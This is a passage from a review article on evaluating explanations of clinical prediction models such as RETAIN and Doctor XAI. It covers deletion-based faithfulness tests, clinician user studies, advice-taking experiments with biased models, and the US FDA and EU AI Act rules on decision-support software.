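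Serrano and Smith had already found something similar in 2019. Removing items in order of weight times gradient changed the model's decision after far fewer removals than removing them in order of weight alone. But ranking by gradient alone worked almost as well, so the good results for gradient-weighted attention may come more from the gradient than from the attention. The 2026 benchmark can't settle this because it had no gradient-only version.

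The studies' results on attribution methods are also more consistent than their main findings suggest. SHAP did far better than attention weights in the 2022 study. In the 2026 study, it beat the random ranking every time and lost mainly to faster methods that the 2022 study hadn't tried. Developers using Dipole or a transformer should therefore compute an attribution instead of displaying the attention weights.

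There is less evidence on RETAIN. Among these studies, only Yu and colleagues tested it, using one measure on one dataset, and none compared its contributions with integrated gradients on the same trained model. A developer could easily do this by ranking each patient's codes both ways, deleting the top few from each ranking, and seeing which deletion changed the prediction more. If the contributions did as well, the developer would have no reason to replace them, since they take almost no time to compute.

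### Records that no patient would have

Deletion tests can also mislead, because deleting codes can create records unlike any in the training data. If the developer deletes diabetes but leaves insulin, the model receives a combination it has rarely or never seen, and its prediction may change because the record is unusual. Keeping only the top codes alters the record even more. A patient with fifty visits may be left with two codes and forty-eight empty visits.

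What happens to an empty visit can matter more than the deleted code. Suppose a RETAIN model has a bias of −2 and a patient has two visits, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. At full weight, the first visit's codes would add 2 to the risk score, and the only code at the second visit would add 3. The score is 0.4 + 2.4 − 2 = 0.8, a risk of 0.69. Now delete the code at the second visit:

- If the empty visit stays in the record and keeps its weight of 0.8, the score is 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 and the risk is 0.17.
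- If the visit disappears too, the first visit gets a weight of 1, the score is 2 − 2 = 0 and the risk is 0.50.

For the same patient, model and code, comprehensiveness is 0.52 in one case and 0.19 in the other. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights for a related reason. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk toward zero in a way that never happened during training.

Models also differ in how much their performance drops when any codes are missing. When Yu and colleagues hid a random 75% of the diagnoses in their MIMIC-IV test data, Recall@20 fell by 25% for SHy and by 59% for AdaCare. Deleting almost any codes from AdaCare's input would therefore have a large effect, which alone could make its explanations look more comprehensive than SHy's. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing explanation methods on one model, but comparing different models requires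 a random control for each.

A deletion test can also favor methods that resemble it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros measure the change in the model's output from a record without the codes to the real one, and a deletion test makes nearly the same comparison in reverse. A method that compares the patient with an average patient might score worse even if its results are correct for that comparison.

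Measures of faithfulness can also give conflicting results. One alternative measure is the fraction of the inputs a developer has to remove before the model changes its decision. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that the explanations that score best on this measure can have the worst sufficiency.

Measurements that change gradually, such as heart rate, also make testing harder. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025), Yadav and Subbian report that methods that use gradients, hide inputs or shuffle inputs all often work poorly on intensive care data. For instance, if a developer hides one hour of a patient's heart rate, the hours on either side still roughly reveal it.

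A developer can make the altered records more realistic by deleting related codes together, such as diabetes and insulin, including every repeat of both. The developer can also replace a code with a common, harmless one instead of leaving a gap, although the result then depends on the replacement. Hiding random codes during training also helps, because the model has then been trained on incomplete records. However, this produces a different model, so a hospital that runs the test on it has to use that model for its patients too.

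## Asking clinicians what they need from an explanation

A developer can test faithfulness on a computer, but has to ask clinicians whether an explanation makes sense to them. Such studies variously measure what clinicians say they want, whether they find a particular explanation plausible, and whether they understand it. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on another, since a doctor may ask for a list of risk factors, find it plausible and still misread it.

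Many papers skip this step. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases for studies that tested AI explanations on users. Early screening left 274 healthcare papers that looked suitable. Of these, 84 had no user study, 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and only 82 met all the criteria. The screening had already removed papers that plainly involved no users, so the share of all papers on explanations that test them on users is probably much lower.

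### What clinicians asked for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half of the ten were still in training. They discussed hypothetical tools. In the intensive care scenario, an alarm warns of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient the clinician wasn't worried about. In the emergency scenario, a model gives a high-risk score to a patient who appears well.

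The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables had driven a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgment. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was and, in intensive care, what had changed in the patient's condition. Examples of similar patients seemed useful for diagnosis but not in an emergency.

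Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that an explanation should also help clinicians decide what to do next. Age may strongly affect a prediction, for example, but pointing it out doesn't help if the next step is the same at every age. RETAIN's contribution scores don't do this by themselves, because they rank codes by their effect on the predicted risk. An old valve disease may rank first even though the doctor could do more about a drug further down the list.

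These interviews are better evidence of what clinicians consider reasonable than of what they would use. Most participants already knew about clinical machine learning. The interviewers also had prepared questions about specific kinds of explanation, such as "Are the set of top measurements that are driving the prediction useful?" It is easy to say yes to that question. When the clinicians explained what explainability meant to them, four of the ten mentioned the variables behind the model's decision.

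Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *VBridge*, got more specific requests by giving clinicians something to criticize. They worked on predicting complications after surgery with six heart specialists, averaging 17 years of experience, at a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. All six saw a rough mock-up that used SHAP values, and three later tried a prototype. All six wanted the display to group related inputs and link each one to the patient's original records. One said that finding the right records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.

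Four of the six clinicians cared only about the factors that raised the risk, while the other two also wanted to see those that lowered it. RETAIN can serve either group because its contributions have a positive or negative sign. Dipole's attention weights are never negative, so they can't show either group which factors raise the risk and which lower it.

Clinicians' needs also vary with the decision. A nurse quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that a model for assigning beds needed less explanation than one for diagnosing pneumonia. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views, includes two studies in which participants wanted to understand the output but not the model itself. Those participants still need a faithful explanation, because a list of factors that the model ignored can't help anyone understand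 its output.

### Two experts on a RETAIN display

*RetainVis* is the most direct source on what medical experts think of the contributions RETAIN assigns to codes. The tool plots a patient's codes on a timeline, with height indicating each code's contribution, and shows the predicted risk after each visit. Users can add or delete codes, or move a visit to another date, and see how the prediction changes.

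Two experts commented on the display, and both wanted less information. One imagined an ideal tool as a "conversation partner" and warned that the contributions gave doctors one more thing to check, which could get in the way of a decision. The other found parts of the display unintuitive at first sight. Both preferred a simple display that highlights a few important points and shows the reasons only on request. This surprised the researchers, who had expected more information to lead to more precise diagnoses.

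The longer case study in *RetainVis* follows a fictitious analyst, Jane, so it shows what the tool can do but not how people use it. Jane finds a patient who developed heart failure although the model had predicted a risk of only 0.076. She deletes the patient's injuries from the record, moves some visits closer together, and tells the model to increase the contributions of hypertension and three other codes. After retraining, the model predicts a risk of 0.600. But Jane already knew the outcome and had changed both the record and the model, so the example is mainly evidence that users can push a model toward explanations they find plausible. The researchers acknowledge that they had not tested whether the tool helps people solve problems.

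*RetainVis* appears to be the only published study in which medical experts commented on RETAIN's contribution scores. *Predicting Postoperative Hospital Stays Using Nursing Narratives* used physicians as a benchmark for the accuracy of RETAIN's predictions. Experts reviewed Dipole's embeddings, and Choi and colleagues interpreted GRAM's attention weights themselves. Most of what clinicians have said about explanations therefore concerns other models.

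### Whether the explanations looked plausible

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a system whose explanations also come from attention. The 16 participants worked or trained at hospitals in China: 11 physicians, two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Those in kidney medicine judged whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and those in obstetrics judged the risk of premature birth. Each assessed five patients from a plain summary and five with AICare. AICare showed a timeline of the predicted risk, a ranked list of factors (largely laboratory values, not billing codes), text written by a language model and charts of other patients.

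On average, the participants rated the timeline 83 out of 100 for usefulness and the list of factors 81. Their trust depended heavily on whether the factors looked plausible. One chief physician distrusted the system when it gave priority to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, where she thought this made no medical sense. Another objected when the text mentioned a digestive disease that the patient did not have. But a third physician welcomed the unexpected emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone, saying it "opened up my thinking".

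The digestive disease was an error that anyone could check against the record. Cystatin C is harder to judge. The model may have relied on it, which would make the explanation faithful but the model questionable, or it may have hardly used it, which would make the attention weight misleading. The screen would look the same in both cases, so the physician had good reason to be suspicious but couldn't tell whether the model or the explanation was at fault.

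### Whether clinicians understood them

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems. A recurrent network predicted whether a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five synthetic patients, participants saw three explanations:

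- Integrated gradients, which showed how much each measurement had raised or lowered the risk.
- A counterfactual, which showed changes to the measurements that would bring the risk below a cutoff.
- A rule, which listed conditions that were enough to keep the risk above the cutoff.

After each explanation, they rated several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Average agreement | Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Rule |
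|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It improved my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Integrated gradients did best on all three, but every average lies between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". Brown and colleagues also caution that such self-reports don't always match objective measures. A direct test of understanding would use questions with right and wrong answers, such as whether the predicted risk would fall below the cutoff if the patient's heart rate were normal.

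The participants also ranked the five most important measurements for each patient, and could revise the ranking after each explanation. Integrated gradients led them to change the rank of 0.81 measurements on average. Brown and colleagues infer that explanations can improve decisions, but the revised rankings weren't necessarily better. The patient tables also contained only 13 of the model's 55 inputs, and all 13 appeared in at least one explanation, so participants could hardly notice if the model had overlooked something important.

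Clinicians can also disagree about whether the same explanation is clear. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) studied ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, half from infectious diseases and half from emergency medicine. The task was to decide whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in the hospital. For each patient, the clinicians saw SHAP values, a decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how variables affect one another's probabilities). They rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide.

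Two clinicians rated every case, and their agreement was poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, no pair reached 0.4 for any of the three methods. Preferences also differed by specialty, with the infectious disease specialists choosing SHAP as the most suitable method 72% of the time and the emergency doctors 44%. One emergency doctor liked the decision tree because it resembled the flowcharts he already used. If only one clinician had rated each case, the study would have missed much of this variation.

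### Why approval is weak evidence

Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half of the model's predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were. They still agreed with 86 of the 100 predictions they assessed, including at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

The explanations may not have caused this. "Wrong" meant that the prediction differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and many of these patients seem to have been borderline cases. The correct predictions came first, which may have built trust, and nobody assessed the predictions without explanations. But although the clinicians liked SHAP, they were clearly not able to spot errors.

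Clinicians' approval is even weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. They can compare the explanation with the patient's record and with medical knowledge, but not with the network's calculations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". If clinicians rate explanations this way, they will rate a misleading explanation that names the usual risk factors above a faithful explanation of a bad model.

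*Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026) describes an extreme case, a system that predicts the codes a patient will receive next. A language model writes a reason for each predicted code, but only after the system has fixed the list and its order. The reason therefore has no influence on the ranking, though it may be medically sound and cite the record correctly. A physician's approval of the reason would not be evidence of why the system ranked a code first.

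A plausible explanation can also hide a problem with the data. *RetainVis* checked the codes that contributed most to its heart failure predictions against medical knowledge, and counted carvedilol as a success because it is a major treatment for heart failure. But the patients weren't supposed to have a heart failure diagnosis yet. Carvedilol also treats high blood pressure, so doctors may have prescribed it for that. Or they may already have been treating heart failure that nobody had coded, in which case the model was partly detecting a known disease.

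AICare raised the participants' average confidence from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Greater confidence helps only if the decisions are good, and the study was too small to show whether AICare improved them. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight participants, who were right in 25 of 40 assessments without AICare and 29 of 40 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The three junior clinicians among them went from 11 of 15 to 9 of 15, which is also far too little data for a conclusion.

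### How much detail to show

Clinicians tend to prefer short explanations. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of the 39 participants wanted only the few most important factors. Broad categories also shorten a list, but readers have to guess what each category stands for and may guess wrong.

*RetainVis* used 268 diagnosis groups, and "metabolic disorders" made a relatively large contribution to predicting heart failure. The researchers supported this by noting that hemochromatosis, a disease of excess iron, can cause heart failure. But the ICD-10 block called "metabolic disorders" also includes high cholesterol, which is far more common, so most of these patients probably did not have hemochromatosis. Almost any broad group contains some disease that would make the explanation plausible. A broad group also gives the doctor little to act on, because excess iron and high cholesterol are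 treated very differently.

A single code can also be the wrong unit for an explanation. A doctor may think of poorly controlled diabetes as one problem, while the explanation splits it into a diagnosis code, several insulin prescriptions and an eye examination. The ICD hierarchy can't join them because it covers only diagnoses. Some codes also reflect the type of care more than the illness. In *RetainVis*, one influential code came from a traditional Korean system that sorts people into four constitutional types. The code may mostly have indicated that a patient visited traditional clinics.

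The display by Cheng and colleagues lets clinicians choose the level of detail. It lists groups first, lets them open a group to see its members, and links the members to the original records. RETAIN's contributions suit this design because they can be added up within a group. However, if one code contributes 0.9 and another −0.8, the total of 0.1 makes the group look unimportant, so the display should show the positive and negative totals separately.

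If the developer grouped the codes before training, the link to the record can still show the patient's specific diagnosis, but the display should make clear that the model received only the code group.

### How to run such a study

Several of the problems above are avoidable:

1. **Test faithfulness first.** Otherwise the researchers don't know which explanations are right.
2. **Recruit future users.** People who helped build the tool shouldn't judge it, and the report should give the number of participants from each profession.
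3. **Mix the cases.** Include high and low risks and right and wrong predictions, in random order.
4. **Ask for a judgment before and after.** Participants first assess the patient from the record alone. Bergomi and colleagues recommend this for future studies, and some of the clinicians who worked with Cheng and colleagues preferred to work in this order anyway.
5. **Keep the questions separate.** Ask whether participants want the explanation, whether it looks plausible, and what it means.
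6. **Have at least two people rate each case,** and report how often they disagree.

Researchers can test understanding by asking participants how the risk would change if a certain code were deleted, then rerunning the model to check their answers. With RETAIN, someone who reads the display correctly may still answer wrongly, because the contributions don't include changes in the attention weights. A developer would want to know about such mistakes because they would come from a flaw in the display.

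Researchers can measure preferences by watching what participants do as well as by asking them. Keeping a display on during real work is a better sign of its value than a high rating. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), five medical experts sorted research articles by type with the help of highlighted words. In the second phase, they could choose how to display the highlights or turn them off.

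The study also needs a control with deliberately wrong explanations. Random codes alone are too easy to reject, so some of the wrong explanations should look sensible. Take the patient with twelve codes and a predicted heart failure risk of 0.60. Participants could see one of these three versions, all in the same format:

| Version | Codes shown as most important | Risk after deleting them |
|---|---|---|
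| Real | Dysrhythmia, valve disease | 0.25 |
| Wrong but plausible | Hypertension, diabetes | 0.58 |
| Wrong and implausible | Skin disorder, flu vaccination | 0.59 |

Suppose participants give the real explanation an average plausibility rating of 4.2 out of 5, the plausible fake 4.1, and the explanation with odd codes 1.8. They rejected the odd codes but rated the fake almost as highly as the real explanation, so their approval is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

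The participants could hardly have done better with a fixed list of codes, because nothing on the screen showed what the model had used. An editor like the one in *RetainVis* would let them check by deleting hypertension and diabetes and seeing that the risk barely changes. Giving the editor to half of the participants would show whether it helps them catch the fakes.

Participants should know in advance that some explanations are wrong, and learn afterward which ones. The study should use past or invented cases, so that a wrong explanation can't affect anyone's care.

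## Measuring whether explanations improve clinical decisions

Clinicians can like and understand an explanation and still decide as they would have without it. To find out whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to compare the decisions of clinicians who see it with those of clinicians who don't. Both groups need to see the model's prediction, because otherwise any improvement may come from the prediction alone.

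### Accuracy, advice-taking and bad advice

The most direct measure is accuracy, the share of cases that clinicians get right. Many studies instead measure how far clinicians move toward the model's advice, using a ratio called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}|}$$

Suppose a nurse puts a patient's chance of a heart attack at 40%. The model then predicts a heart attack, which counts as 100%, and the nurse raises the estimate to 60%. The nurse has moved 20 of the 60 points between the first estimate and the model's prediction, so the weight of advice is 20/60, or 0.33. It would have been 0 if the nurse had ignored the model and 1 if the nurse had raised the estimate to 100%.

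The ratio depends on the initial estimate, so a nurse who starts at 80% and also moves up by 20 points gets a weight of 1 instead of 0.33. It doesn't account for the direction of the change, so a nurse who starts at 40% and moves down to 20% gets 0.33. The ratio is undefined if the initial estimate already equals the advice.

More importantly, following advice improves a decision only when the advice is right. The user studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed include several that used the weight of advice, and one that counted how often explanations led participants to change to a right or a wrong decision. The second kind of count is more informative, as this invented example with 100 yes-or-no cases shows:

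| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice when it was right (80 cases) | 70 | 76 |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (100 cases) | 80 | 82 |

The explanations raised accuracy by two points, but only by making clinicians more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice. Suppose the model gets worse, perhaps because a hospital changes its coding, and is right in only 60 cases of 100. If clinicians accept and reject advice at the same rates as before, they make 72.5 correct decisions without explanations and 69 with them. In this example, the explanations help only if the model is right more than about 73% of the time. A study that tests only correct advice would not detect this problem.

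### How Doctor XAI explains a prediction

The closest test of explanations for models like RETAIN used a method called Doctor XAI. Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020), in *Doctor XAI*, set out to explain Doctor AI, a recurrent network by Choi and colleagues that predicts the diagnoses of the next visit. Doctor XAI doesn't use the network's weights at all. It imitates the network's behavior around one patient with a decision tree, which is simple enough to read, in four steps:

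1. Find the real patients whose records are most similar to the patient's.
2. Make artificial patients by deleting diagnoses from those records.
3. Run the network on the artificial patients.
4. Train a decision tree to reproduce the network's predictions, and take the branch that applies to the original patient as the explanation.

The method uses the ICD-9 hierarchy in the first two steps. To compare two codes, it finds their closest shared ancestor and computes

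$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2D}{a + b + 2D}$$

where $D$ is the number of steps from that ancestor to the top of the hierarchy, and $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of steps from the two codes to the ancestor. Low blood sodium (276.1) and acidosis (276.2) share category 276, which is three steps from the top, so their similarity is 6/(1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. Low blood sodium and high cholesterol (272.0) share only a block two steps from the top, so theirs is 4/(2 + 2 + 4) = 0.5. Two codes from different chapters have a similarity of 0. The method then compares visits by the cost of turning one list of codes into the other, and compares patients by matching up their visits in order.

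When Doctor XAI makes artificial patients, it deletes all codes in a category together. Panigutti and colleagues give the example of a patient with seven different codes in three categories. Deleting codes individually allows 2⁷ = 128 combinations, many of which remove one form of a disease and leave a nearly identical one. Deleting whole categories allows only 2³ = 8. This reduces the problem of repeated diagnoses in deletion tests, but it misses related codes that the hierarchy separates. Deleting diabetes (250) would leave diabetic retinopathy (362.01) in the record, because ICD-9 puts it in another chapter.

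A decision tree can't take a sequence of visits as input, so the method turns each code's history into one number. A code gets 0.5 for appearing at the last visit, 0.25 for the one before, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on, halving each time. These values are added, so a code that appears at the last and third-to-last visits gets 0.625. In one of the paper's examples, the tree's rule required a value above 0.12 for acute kidney failure (584.5), so the diagnosis had to appear at least once in the last three visits.

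Panigutti and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 MIMIC-III patients. They measured how well the tree reproduced the network's predictions for artificial patients left out of the tree's training, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement. When they started from ten similar patients, the full method scored 0.89 and a version without the hierarchy scored 0.77. When they started from 50, the scores were 0.79 and 0.78. Part of the full method's advantage may come from an easier test, since deleting whole categories produces less varied patients than the other version's random changes.

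The network did not predict well on these data. Its top ten predictions included 35.0% of the true diagnosis groups, while listing each patient's most frequent past diagnoses found 38.3%. Panigutti and colleagues say that accuracy was not their goal, which is reasonable for testing an explanation method but does not justify showing such predictions to a doctor.

### The experiment with health professionals

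Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, tested Doctor XAI online with 28 health care workers: 20 nurses, 5 doctors, a health care assistant, a dietetic assistant and an ambulance dispatcher. Participants estimated the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack, first from the patient's diagnoses and then again after seeing the model's prediction.

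Each participant assessed two similar patients. For one, the screen showed only the prediction. For the other, it also highlighted in blue the diagnoses that had influenced the prediction, highlighted in yellow any missing diagnoses that would have changed it, and summarized both in a sentence or two. The researchers randomized the order. RETAIN could produce the blue highlights but not the yellow ones, because its formula gives absent codes a contribution of zero.

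| | Prediction only | With explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice (median) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Change in confidence | No clear difference | | 0.869 |
| Stated trust in the system | No clear difference | | 0.881 |
| Intention to use the system | No clear difference | | 0.076 |

At least half of the participants ignored or nearly ignored the prediction when it came without an explanation. With the explanation, the typical participant moved almost a third of the way toward the model's answer. Someone who started at 40% would end at about 59%.

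This is fairly good evidence that the explanation changed the participants' estimates, but not that it improved their judgment. The researchers chose only patients for whom the model had correctly predicted a heart attack, so any estimate that moved toward the model's advice became more accurate. They acknowledge this limitation. An explanation that made people trust every prediction, right or wrong, would have produced the same result.

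Many participants were unhappy with the explanation but were influenced by it anyway, which Panigutti and colleagues suggest may be a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. A 24-year-old doctor had expected the explanation to make the decision easier but found that it became "a lengthy and arduous process". Without an explanation, participants who were less familiar with judging heart attack risk followed the advice more.

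The experiment had no group that saw a false explanation, so it could not show whether the content of the explanation mattered. Randomly chosen blue dots might have moved the estimates just as much. The model also answered only yes or no, and the formula treated yes as 100%. One doctor wanted the model to give a number, as the participants had to. A participant who took "yes" to mean a 70% chance and moved from 40% to 70% would have followed the advice fully but received a weight of only 0.5.

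In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (2023), Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues redesigned the display in response to such feedback, partly by revealing information in stages. The paper reports evidence that explanations increase trust, but this is true only if trust means following advice, since participants in the 2022 experiment did not report trusting the system more.

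### Explanations of biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that did test bad advice. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case could involve pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians worked in 13 states and assessed nine cases each, with 226 randomly assigned to see explanations with the AI predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

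Some predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray. For a biased model, the heat maps highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease.

| Condition | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
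| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

In the study, predictions alone produced a gain of 2.9 points, and predictions with explanations produced a gain of 4.4, the figure that summaries often quote. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the explanations may have added nothing.

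For the biased models, the explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They could therefore have prevented more than half of the loss or added to it, so the experiment doesn't prove that explanations are useless against bias. But clinicians who saw the heat maps still did far worse than clinicians with no AI, so the explanations didn't come close to solving the problem.

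This result may be too pessimistic for models that use medical codes. A list of codes names the inputs, whereas a heat map shows only where on an image the model responded, and the doctor has to guess what it responded to. If a pneumonia model relied on age and the top line of the explanation was "age 83", many doctors would probably notice. But RETAIN and Dipole don't receive the patient's age, so a similar bias in them would work through codes that are common in old age, such as cataract surgery, and would be harder to recognize. An unfaithful explanation might not list those codes.

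### Clinical language and later reviews

The wording of an explanation also affects how much clinicians follow a model's advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur and colleagues (2025) asked 63 surgeons and physicians to decide on blood products for patients before surgery. The average weight of advice was 0.50 with the model's result alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart added, and 0.73 with both a SHAP chart and an explanation in clinical language.

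A SHAP chart resembles a chart of RETAIN's contributions, since both give each input a positive or negative amount. A developer might therefore expect a written explanation to make doctors follow RETAIN's advice more often too. Whether that is desirable depends on how often the advice is right. The explanation also adds medical reasoning that the model may not have used, so it could persuade doctors without describing the prediction more accurately.

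Studies of medical images suggest that explanations often add little to accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant, and it could partly come from practice because the surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence.

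The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The one it considers most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to three types of explanation and found that counterfactuals were best for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't experts, and those three outcomes don't show whether explanations improve decisions.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, as the researchers acknowledge. In such a study, anything that makes people trust the advice more will also improve their accuracy.

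There is hardly any evidence on whether attention-based explanations improve clinical decisions. The AICare study was too small to settle the question, and it couldn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because clinicians saw either both or neither. A proper test of RETAIN would show all clinicians the same predictions, some of them wrong, and randomly assign them to see the real contributions, false but plausible ones, or none. If the real contributions are useful, the clinicians who see them should reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones.

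### Whether validation is enough

Some researchers think explanations of individual predictions are the wrong goal. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods can't reassure a doctor that a particular prediction is right. An explanation often only approximates the model, and people tend to fill its gaps with what they would have looked for themselves. A doctor who sees a heat map over the diseased part of a lung may assume that the model detected the disease, though it may have responded to something else in the same place.

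Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation on data from several hospitals and different groups of patients, instead of relying on explanations. Doctors already accept treatments on this basis. They prescribed acetaminophen for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials had shown that it worked. Ghassemi and colleagues still think explanations can help developers find faults in a model, such as leaked codes for brain death in models that predict mortality.

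*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà et al., 2025) accepts many of the criticisms of current explanation methods but argues that validation alone can't prevent clinicians from losing control over decisions. A doctor who receives only a number can follow it or ignore it, but needs to know what it is based on to contest it.

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients, and a billing clerk has entered a code for valve disease in the wrong patient's record. Testing on other patients, however extensive, can show that one prediction in ten is wrong, but not which one. A faithful explanation that listed valve disease first would let the doctor see the mistake, because the doctor knows that this patient's valves are healthy. The physician who caught AICare's error about a digestive disease did something similar.

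The experiments so far favor Ghassemi and colleagues on what explanations achieve in practice. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did not bring clinicians' accuracy with biased models back to the baseline. Reporting validation results separately by age would have exposed the model that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. But nobody has properly tested the kind of case that best supports Cinà and colleagues, in which the doctor knows something about the patient that the model doesn't.

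The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a hospital can require validation before it installs a model and still show doctors the basis of each prediction. The remaining disagreement is about what to do with an accurate model that nobody can explain faithfully. Ghassemi and colleagues would use it if it had passed rigorous tests. Adding a chart of attention weights to such a model would be worse than showing no explanation, because doctors would be accepting or contesting reasons that did not produce the prediction.

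### What the US guidance asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software is exempt under a 2016 law. The FDA replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026) and issued the current version on 29 January. The guidance is not legally binding, but the criteria it interprets are law.

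Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

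To meet the last criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling:

- state the intended use, users and patients
- identify the inputs and the quality of data they require
- describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was built on and how well it did in validation
- give relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

FDA adds that professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to their patient. RETAIN's contribution scores could help with this. However, FDA also says that users should be able to understand what the information behind a recommendation means, so a broad category such as "cardiac dysrhythmia" would be a weak basis for review.

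In these four recommendations, FDA does not ask developers to show that an explanation is faithful or improves decisions, although it says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's recommendation. The four recommendations devote as much space to validation as to explanation, which is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues want. FDA also warns against overloading users with information.

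FDA also doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations, and it notes that automation bias is stronger under time pressure. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software would remain a regulated device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. A model that predicts heart failure months ahead is therefore more likely to fall outside device regulation than one that warns of imminent death in intensive care, however good the second model's explanations are.

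### What the EU rules ask for and when

The EU's AI Act makes transparency a duty for high-risk systems instead of a way to avoid regulation. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must come with instructions that describe their accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, give information that helps explain their output. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people responsible for it must be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't prescribe attention weights or any other method of explanation.

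According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, the EU AI Act classes AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and must be assessed by an outside body before sale. The Act also lists uses that are high-risk in themselves, including the triage of emergency patients.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

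| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The timeline also lists "transparency rules" as applying since 2 August 2026. These are the Article 50 rules on matters such as telling people they are dealing with a chatbot. They do not include the duty to make a high-risk system's output interpretable.

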